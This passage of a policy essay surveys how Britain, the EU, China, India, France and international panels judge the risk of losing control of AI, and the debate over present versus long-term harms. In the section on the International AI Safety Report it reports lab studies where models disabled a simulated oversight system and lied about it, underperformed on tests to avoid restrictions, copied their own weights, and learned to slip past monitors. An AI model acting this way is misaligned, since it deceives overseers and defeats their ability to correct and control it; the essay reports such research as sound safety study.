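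The lack of mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest gap to close. Reporting costs little, and officials do not need to predict which dangers will appear. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, would require essential services such as hospitals to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Ministers have not described a similar duty for a developer whose AI agent carries out the attack, even though the developer may understand the attack sooner than the victim does.

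Controls on internal use matter more to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but they are much harder for Britain to enforce. The committee acknowledged that most of the companies building the best models are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could regulate work in London and set conditions for selling models in Britain, but it would need American consent to send an inspector into a Californian data centre, and a company might respond to strict conditions by launching its models elsewhere.

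A power to stop has a similar limit. Ministers could order a company to switch off a service that runs on its own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run copies anywhere, and an order to stop comes too late. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and could spread widely through the British economy. Checks could prevent this spread only if they happened before release, and these models will usually be released abroad.

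The MPs argued that safety rules would help the economy because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. This case did not rest on a forecast of superintelligence. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, and put the gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. The lower estimate implies about £12 billion. The argument should appeal to ministers who want growth, but it holds only if the benefit of greater trust outweighs the harm from delaying useful products.

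The committee thought no single approach would be enough, so it suggested combining specific rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty would cover dangers that Parliament has not foreseen. But a developer cannot easily know whether it has complied until someone defines how much risk is acceptable, which is why the committee listed that gap first.

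### The prime minister's warning

On 29 November, the directors of AISI wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors reported that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were "highly uncertain".

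That sentence contains both "could" and "highly uncertain" but no probability, so readers could take it to mean a chance of 5% or 50%. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a plainer statement from the letter, in which the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This judgement concerns present knowledge, which AISI is well placed to assess, and does not depend on when AGI might arrive. Under the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 principle of justified confidence, companies should not deploy such systems until better evidence exists.

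Burnham set out four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

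Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in *Guardrails for growth*, and they do match its calls for incident reporting and independent checks. But Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

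For the moment, the Prime Minister's Office was only asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with independent tests. Companies could therefore refuse, which was the weakness Byrne's committee had identified. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, but he gave no date for a British law on frontier AI. By convention, the government should respond to the committee's report by 18 January 2027.

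## What have other governments and international bodies concluded?

Advisers to the French and Dutch governments gave superintelligence little weight between 2018 and 2024. The European Union, China and India have since named loss of control as a risk to prepare for, though only the EU has backed this with legal duties on AI developers. In 2026, two international expert panels found that methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were still unproven, and both left governments to decide what to do.

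### France and the Netherlands

French legislators were at first more concerned about fear of AI than about superintelligence. In a 2017 report published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, they listed "catastrophist" depictions of AI as a constraint on research, because such depictions made the work less acceptable to the public.

Later that year, the prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to propose a national AI strategy. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) mentioned the "myth of the Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, among the new stories and fears that AI's successes had encouraged, and described existential threats as "purely speculative". They were more interested in everyday algorithms, which select the news people see and affect who gets a job or a loan, often with results that no one can explain.

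They also had a political reason to distrust grand stories about AI. They thought the people building the technology helped shape these stories, and that California's dominance encouraged the belief that AI could develop in only one way. France would then have to follow a path that foreign companies had chosen.

Neither reason bears on whether anyone could build or control a superintelligent machine. But in 2018 the unequal effects of everyday algorithms were well documented, while the evidence on superintelligence was almost entirely theoretical. Villani and colleagues proposed audits of AI systems, research on explaining their decisions, and collective rights over data. Their discussion of human control dealt with predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

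The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent advisory body, took a similar view in *Mission AI* (2021). It compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed society over decades as people found uses for them and wrote rules for them. The council treated General AI as speculation and focused on narrow systems. The first of its five tasks for the government was "demystification", which meant replacing exaggerated hopes and fears with a realistic picture. It recommended public registers of the algorithms that officials use, and the Dutch government opened one in December 2022.

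Comparing AI with electricity helps predict how slowly offices and hospitals will change, but it is less helpful for judging the risk of losing control of AI. Unlike a power station, an AI system might find ways around its operators' instructions.

France returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) rejected "horror scenarios" and stated that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". This was true of the systems of March 2024, and few of the people who feared superintelligence would have disagreed, because they were worried about later systems.

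The commission warned that France risked "losing control of our future", by which it meant dependence on the United States and China. It proposed public investment of 5 billion euros a year for five years, about 0.3% of public spending, and a separate 10-billion-euro fund for French AI. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of the idea that AI will take over.

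Yet the French Artificial Intelligence Commission also wanted a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and define how to audit them. Its reasons were cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Someone who feared loss of control could want the same organisation, though its standards would have to cover AI that developers use internally. The commission planned to begin with a coalition of like-minded countries, which might exclude China.

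### The European Union, China and India

The European Parliament considered superintelligence before the White House did. In May 2016, a draft resolution on robotics warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, might threaten "the survival of the species". By the time Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, legislators had removed the warning about survival and described smarter-than-human machines as a possibility in "the long-term". The resolution dealt mainly with liability for damage that robots cause.

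The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, says that international work has identified a need to watch for problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and for models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators therefore relied on others' assessments rather than estimating the danger themselves.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

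A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and may proceed only if the model stays within that level.

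This goes further than the British or American arrangements of 2026, which mostly depend on companies' consent. But each company proposes its own limit. A developer that considers loss of control very unlikely could set a lenient one, and officials would need considerable expertise to show that the developer was wrong. Signing the code is voluntary, although a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

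Chinese officials have described the danger more vividly. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people. A national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre published version 2.0 a year later. It made preventing loss of control a guiding principle, citing rapid advances in AI. It also proposed grading AI systems by their capability and by where and how widely they are used, with stricter precautions for higher grades.

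The framework is guidance, so a Chinese company would not break the law merely by ignoring the passages on loss of control. Still, the framework weakens a common argument against regulation in the West, that Chinese officials do not take the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence that China would slow its own developers.

India's electronics and IT ministry lists loss of control among the risks in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, along with malicious use, bias and threats to national security. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws can deal with most of the risks. They recommend a national database of AI incidents and a group of officials to coordinate policy. An incident database could help with small failures that come before a large one, but existing laws on fraud or data protection would do little to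 contain an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second *International AI Safety Report* for the countries that had met at Bletchley Park in 2023. A team of more than 30 wrote it, and the British AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat. According to the report, 29 nations nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. The advisers gave technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate, so a government's nominee could not veto a finding.

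The writers concentrate on AI systems that actively undermine human control, rather than on people passively giving it away. Active loss of control requires three conditions:

- **Capability.** AI systems must be able to do things such as deceive their supervisors, carry out long plans, copy themselves and resist attempts to stop them.
- **Propensity.** They must tend to use these abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody directs them to or because training has given them the wrong goal.
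- **Opportunity.** People must deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to cloud computers or permission to move money.

Removing any one of these would prevent the disaster. Governments can most easily influence the third, because they can restrict what an AI system may connect to without knowing how its goals formed. But an AI agent without access to anything important could be much less useful to a company.

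For the first condition, Bengio and colleagues had only laboratory evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would restrict their use. In one study, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

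Two experiments show how the second condition can arise. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin. In the other, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more accurate. Neither system was hostile, and both scored well on the measure their trainers used.

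Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. The assessment does not choose between these views or estimate the probability of loss of control. It concludes that current systems do not pose an immediate risk of it, and that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's warning signs would develop into such a risk.

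Trust in monitoring now looks like the weakest part of the optimists' case. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Training a model not to evade oversight can also teach it to produce answers that get past the monitor. The optimists can reply that people have so far noticed the failures and stopped them. But nobody can count the failures that went unnoticed, and the reply is reassuring only while supervisors remain better at detecting deception than models are at hiding it.

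The report's evidence dates from before December 2025. It concluded that a full loss of control was beyond current AI, partly because AI could not yet operate by itself for long periods. That conclusion may still hold, but the incidents of the following summer weakened this reason, which was one of the main ones, because the agents involved had worked unsupervised for hours or days.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations because its purpose is to give governments shared scientific evidence. This also makes agreement easier, since advisers from China, Saudi Arabia, France and Kenya can agree that a model disabled a monitor in an experiment without agreeing on whether to license AI developers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes much the same approach.

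The disadvantage is that a government can welcome the report and do nothing. The report does identify decisions that governments face, such as whether to limit AI systems' access and permissions. According to the report, nobody has established how dangerous a model must be before safeguards should become compulsory. Science alone cannot set that threshold, because it also depends on how much risk a society will accept.

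### The UN panel's preliminary report

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created an AI scientific panel with a broader membership. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from every region, including two each from the United States and China. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027.

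The panel describes loss of control in more urgent terms. It finds that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. It adds that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress.

The pace of AI progress partly explains the difference in tone. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. Starting from 30-minute tasks, agents would be able to complete tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes after a year at the slower rate, and four hours at the faster one.

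The panel is sceptical of the usual remedy of having a person check the AI's work, because adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. It would assign people mainly to tasks that are uncertain, depend heavily on context, need ethical judgement or cannot yet be checked automatically. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a deceptive agent could avoid human review by making a dangerous step look routine.

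When it released the report, the United Nations (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This leaves the size of the risk open, as did the British finding in 2023 that nobody could rule out an existential threat. The panel's report gives no probability.

The panel also does not explain the case against worrying about loss of control. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its passages on the subject contain no opposing view. Its examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include jobs, productivity and the environment, but not loss of control. The members declared "broad" agreement with the findings, and none had to endorse every point. Readers can therefore learn more from the February report about what divides experts, and the panel would do well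 to correct this in 2027.

The General Assembly asked the panel to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so the panel, like the earlier group, makes no formal recommendations. It sometimes comes close, as when it writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to deal with harm when no identifiable person was in charge.

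The General Assembly also barred the panel from considering military AI. This probably made the panel easier to agree on, but it means the panel can't assess the setting in which an uncontrollable system could have weapons from the start. The UN discusses autonomous weapons in separate talks.

### Why the answers differ

| Country or body | Year | Judgement | Main ground | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
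| France, Villani and colleagues | 2018 | Speculative | Everyday algorithms already affect people's lives | Audits, explainable AI and collective data rights |
| Netherlands, Scientific Council | 2021 | Speculative | Technologies change society through their actual uses | Public education and algorithm registers |
| France, French Artificial Intelligence Commission | 2024 | Not a danger from current AI | Dependence on foreign AI is the greater threat | Investment and a World AI Organization |
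| European Union | 2024–25 | A risk developers must assess | International work on control and alignment | Legal duties for the largest models |
| China | 2025 | A risk to prevent | Rapid advances in AI | Guidance and risk grades |
| India | 2025 | One of several risks | Existing laws cover most risks | No new law, and an incident database |
| International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | Uncertain but potentially extreme | Early signs in laboratory tests | None, by design |
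| UN panel, United Nations | 2026 | Growing, with inadequate oversight | More autonomous agents and deceptive behaviour | None, by mandate |

The dates explain part of the differences. The French and Dutch advisers who called the danger speculative wrote before AI agents could do much, and everyone who wrote in 2025 or 2026 named loss of control as a risk. But the European Parliament's draft had raised concerns about human survival in 2016, and France's commission and the EU's legislators reached quite different positions within a few months of each other in 2024.

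National interest is a better guide to a government's AI policy than to whether it acknowledges the risk of superintelligence. France and China both want to lead in AI, yet China warned of machines seizing power while France's commission dismissed horror scenarios. On policy, China and India chose measures that would hardly slow their own developers, while the EU imposed the strictest duties, which fall mostly on foreign companies. According to the United Nations, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

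The four recent documents share many contributors, which is inevitable in a small field but makes their agreement weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be. Bengio chaired the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two computer scientists, advised on the international report and sit on the UN panel, which cites that report for several of its claims about risk. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's guidelines and also sits on the UN panel.

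The overlap in membership also includes people from the more sceptical side. Joëlle Barral, a researcher at Google DeepMind, belonged to the French commission that dismissed horror scenarios in 2024. Two years later, she sat on the UN panel that found existing oversight inadequate. These conclusions are compatible because the commission was discussing the AI of 2024, while the panel was mainly discussing more autonomous systems.

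The two bodies also had different assignments. France's government wanted a plan for the country's economy and society, so a distant danger was bound to get little space. The countries that met at Bletchley wanted to know about the most advanced AI, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject further to risks that arise at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy and copyright. A report on those risks will naturally give loss of control a prominent place. The UN panel is a better test because it also had to cover health, farming, jobs, languages and children's rights, and it still treated loss of control as one of the main problems.

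## Does attention to superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

Attention to superintelligence probably doesn't make the public care less about present harms, according to the best experiments so far. The effect on officials is less certain, because nobody appears to have measured how their time and budgets changed as concern about superintelligence grew. But official US documents mention discrimination and privacy much more often than AI that pursues its own goals, so any shift in Washington's attention away from present harms has probably been small.

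### The charge of distraction

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, brought this criticism to a wide audience in June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops on AI. She called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum, 2018, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*). She was mainly concerned about algorithms that discriminate by race and sex, such as software that assesses criminals in the United States and leads to harsher sentences for African Americans.

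Critics again argued that attention to superintelligence distracts from present harms in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, warned that such talk moved money and legislative attention away from existing harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that existential risk is mainly a concern of wealthy countries, while places such as Kenya have already suffered from online misinformation. Extinction would affect these places too, but a government with only a few AI specialists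 may have to choose which danger they work on.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction benefits large technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful, which may attract investors, and presents their executives as the experts whom legislators must consult. They add that rules for future models would not cover today's hiring software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show that each supposed effect is real, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it reduces work on present harms. The paper suggests that the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment more simply, and that the investment then increased fear of existential risk. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current problems.

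This is a good reply to the claim that fear of extinction created the investment boom, but a company can exploit a fear it did not create. Companies have also taken both sides, which is a harder problem for the critics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, whereas the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI in 2016. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. A company's commercial interest is therefore weak evidence about which danger deserves more attention.

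### The charge of delay

People who worry about superintelligence make the opposite complaint, that officials use present harms as a reason to put off preparation. *Big bang, low bar* objects to critics who want to dismiss existential risk or treat it as a distant concern. Its title suggests that a danger that could be very large deserves attention even if the evidence for it is limited.

Baum found that many speakers at the 2016 White House workshops put near-term problems ahead of General AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Baum points to similar disputes over nanotechnology and climate change, where the possible harm also lay mostly in the future.

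The official record gives only modest support to the view that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. The US National Science and Technology Council reserved no money for studying long-term risk, but it did not justify its advice by the urgency of other harms. It relied on its forecast that general AI was at least decades away, and on its claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. The House of Lords committee that reported in February 2024 is stronger evidence because it told ministers to pay more attention to near-term risks, but the UK government still kept its institute for testing frontier models.

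A moral disagreement underlies both charges. Baum observes that the principle that all lives count equally can lead people both to oppose racial bias in sentencing and to treat it as minor compared with extinction. If future people count as much as those alive now, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh almost any present injustice. The argument is strong even if only people alive now count, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Many opponents accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone can estimate the chance or do anything useful to reduce it.

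### What happens to public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether such narratives distract the public. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

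The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening text on one topic, either AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

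Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group thought these harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably due to chance.

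The result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. But it covers only the immediate effect of a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a committee with a full schedule must drop some hearings to add others on superintelligence. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

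### What happens to officials' time and budgets

A proper test would compare hearings, staff and spending on present harms before and after concern about superintelligence rose, and adjust for growing interest in AI overall. No such study appears to exist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still treats the effect on official agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

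Two studies of official documents come closest to answering this question. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. An AI model classified the documents by which risks on a list they mentioned. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used the same list to study reports from AI committees in 18 states.

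| Risk | Share of federal documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 6% | 0% |
| Discrimination | 13% | 61% |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 44% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 19% | 50% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 44% |
| Unreliable or insufficiently capable AI | 38% | 22% |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 49% | 16% |
| Races between developers or countries | 37% | 5% |

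Inequality and job quality get very little attention in the federal documents, but AI with its own goals gets hardly more. If something crowded out these topics, it is much more likely to have been security and competition. The broader category of AI with dangerous capabilities appears in 18% of the federal documents, but it also covers abilities that people could misuse, such as hacking.

In the state reports, enthusiasm for AI seems to draw more attention away from present harms than superintelligence does. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and 11 of the 18 hoped to promote economic growth. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, so companies evidently did not need talk of extinction to get a large role in the discussion.

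These counts can include documents that mention a risk in one sentence and do nothing about it. Only 37 of the 87 federal documents that mention discrimination describe detailed measures against it, and the figure for AI with its own goals is 10 of 38. Neither study tracks changes over time, so they can't show whether discrimination would have received more attention if nobody had worried about superintelligence. The federal count also excludes existing civil rights law, which applies to decisions made with software too.

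Other evidence is mixed. The clearest case of displacement is the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and job losses. But President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as AI that evades human control. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, two of which were about journalism and election deepfakes. Individual politicians can also pursue both concerns, as Alex Sobel did in September 2026 with his superintelligence bill and his committee's human rights report.

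Some charitable funding for work on present harms also grew after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, three months after the statement. The second grant was nearly four times as large per year. These grants involve only one donor and one recipient, and they do not show how governments spend their money.

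### Fairness and transparency in the 2016 report

The Council set aside worries about superintelligence in 2016, yet critics still found its proposals on fairness and transparency weak. This suggests that such worries are not the main obstacle to action on present harms.

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the Council's report with those of the House of Commons committee and the European Parliament. They thought all three dealt adequately with many separate issues but lacked an overall view of what AI should do for society. They argued that governments needed "a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics", and feared that without one, companies would decide what a good society with AI looked like.

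Cath and colleagues also had practical complaints. The Council hoped greater transparency would help with fairness and accountability, but did not recommend specific methods. It wanted unbiased data but did not say who would judge whether data were unbiased. It also called for ethical training for engineers, which Cath and colleagues thought could let governments pass responsibility to companies and citizens. They proposed an independent international council on AI and data ethics, guided by the idea of human dignity, though they acknowledged that many people consider dignity an empty concept.

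The Council has a reasonable defence against the broadest criticism. Cath and colleagues concede that none of the reports may have been meant to offer an overall vision. An agency can decide whether a car's brakes are safe without a theory of the good society, and choosing a country's aims is a job for elected politicians. The administration also had only three months left in office. It published a research plan, which Cath and colleagues praised, and a December report on jobs that proposed training and support for workers.

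This defence answers the practical complaints less well. If a program rejects someone's loan application, a general commitment to transparency does little to help them. They need a lender who must explain the decision and an official who can check the explanation.

Hibbard thought the Council had underestimated AI. He wanted the public to have a right to know about every advanced system, and objected that the Council's transparency proposals covered only open data standards and decisions by state and local systems that received federal money. He feared that rich people would buy machines far more intelligent than others could afford, and that ordinary people would no longer understand the most important policy debates. He also expected that machines that talked to children from an early age would be able to manipulate them.

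Hibbard recognised that publishing how AI works could help criminals build dangerous systems. He answered that respectable companies also hide wrongdoing, citing Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software protected as a trade secret. He therefore argued that governments should combine transparency with an effort to detect powerful AI systems, as they do for nuclear weapons. He expected companies to complain that disclosure would hurt their competitive position, but thought the public's right to know should come first.

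The Volkswagen case supports inspection better than publication. A regulator with access to the code could have found the cheating without making the code public. Publishing a frontier AI system's full workings could give copies to people whom nobody could stop from using them. The Council therefore had good reason not to recommend everything Hibbard wanted. But it could have asked developers to disclose what their systems were for, which would have been much less risky. Such disclosure would help both a worker whom software unfairly marks for dismissal and an official looking for a secret General AI project.

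### Attempts at reconciliation

Six days before the Council's report came out, Baum (2016) argued that people could act against near-term and long-term dangers at the same time. His 2018 paper proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. The second group could work together on professional norms, technical research and policy, whether they worried more about biased software or superintelligence. He suggested emphasising near-term problems in practice because more researchers and officials care about them. Habits of responsibility formed now might then last until more powerful systems arrived.

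This is a sensible way to get people working together, but it won't settle how to divide a budget. Some of the shared policies are also too vague to enforce. Baum offers "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society" as a rule that could outlast changes in technology, but a developer could claim that almost any product satisfies it.

Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), saw little competition for money or talent between present and long-term AI concerns, since people's values already draw them to different problems. She accepted that the two might compete for media attention, and suggested that nearly all of it could go to present problems. That concession could make it harder to win public support for long-term precautions.

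Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people focused on present harms and people focused on the distant future have reasons to follow each other's work. Policies and research chosen now could affect what happens when AI is much more powerful, so they should matter to people concerned with the distant future. People working on privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the stronger claim that harm from present systems can itself worsen existential risks. For example, widespread disinformation could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a nuclear crisis. The paper describes such mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

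Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, propose that the two sides agree on policies without first agreeing on the reasons. Most laws pass this way, but such an agreement can break down when officials have to interpret the law and its supporters turn out to have wanted different things.

### Four distinctions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how well people understand them, and how large they could be. A self-driving car whose software has learned mainly on dry roads could fail when it meets floodwater, and an advanced AI agent that runs a power grid could fail in a similar way during a storm unlike any in its training.

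| Distinction | The car in floodwater | The agent running a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI for a narrow task | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Immediate for passengers, but perhaps decades for the law on who is liable | Perhaps years away, with lasting effects |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood from real driving | Uncertain, because people have little experience with such systems |
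| Extremity | A few deaths, or more if a whole fleet has the flaw | Possibly thousands of deaths |

Someone who prefers well-understood problems would work on the car, while someone most concerned about the worst outcomes would work on the grid. Each can accept that the other's problem is real, and both would benefit from research on how software can recognise an unfamiliar situation. The safe response differs, because a car can often pull over, while switching off a power grid in a storm could kill people.

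Prunkl and Whittlestone also note that the Council's report treated "long-term" concerns as concerns about General AI. That definition leaves out current systems whose effects could last for generations. A biased hiring program can keep people out of good jobs without having general intelligence, and their children may still be poorer decades after the employer has replaced the software.

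## Are the right policies the same whether or not the fears are justified?

Many measures make sense whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. For example, hospitals need protection from hackers, and regulators need staff who understand AI. But the case for the most drastic measures, such as a ban on superintelligence or a state programme to build AGI first, depends on whether the fears are justified. For many measures in between, governments can agree on what to do but still need to estimate the danger to decide how much to do and how soon.

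### What the claim requires

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council claimed that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. If *p* is the probability that they are, the expected value of a policy is

*p* × (its value if the fears are justified) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if they are not)

If one policy is best whether or not the fears are justified, it has the highest expected value however likely the danger is. Officials could then stop arguing about that likelihood, because it would not change what they did.

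But to be right whether or not the fears are justified, a policy has to be the best one in both cases, which is much harder than being useful in both. A smoke alarm is useful in any house, but a house with dangerous wiring also needs an electrician. Installing just the alarm is the right policy only if the wiring is sound.

The claim also doesn't distinguish between the different reasons the fears might be unjustified. A government could ignore superintelligence if it is impossible or very distant, but might want to build it before its rivals do if it is coming soon and will be easy to control. People who agree that the fears are unjustified can therefore want very different policies.

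### Why it is plausible

Many precautions work against both kinds of danger. If a company protects its models from theft, criminals cannot use them for hacking, and nobody can run a stolen copy without its maker's safeguards. Tests of whether an AI agent respects limits on its access can prevent a leak of customer data this year and may give early warning of worse behaviour later.

President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, contains several measures that make sense whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Criminals already attack such places, and the same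 repairs would close routes that an escaped AI agent might use.

People with opposite forecasts have since agreed on a list of policies, which is better evidence for the claim than anything in the 2016 report. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, possibly through superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to bring gradual growth, as earlier inventions did. In November 2025, both groups set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *Common Ground* calls for developers to be open about their work, outside auditors to check it, and governments to be able to track progress. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

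Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely gives up little by agreeing to watch for a secret one. But a list of policies both sides accept leaves out the ones they disagree on, so it cannot show that they would choose the same policy overall.

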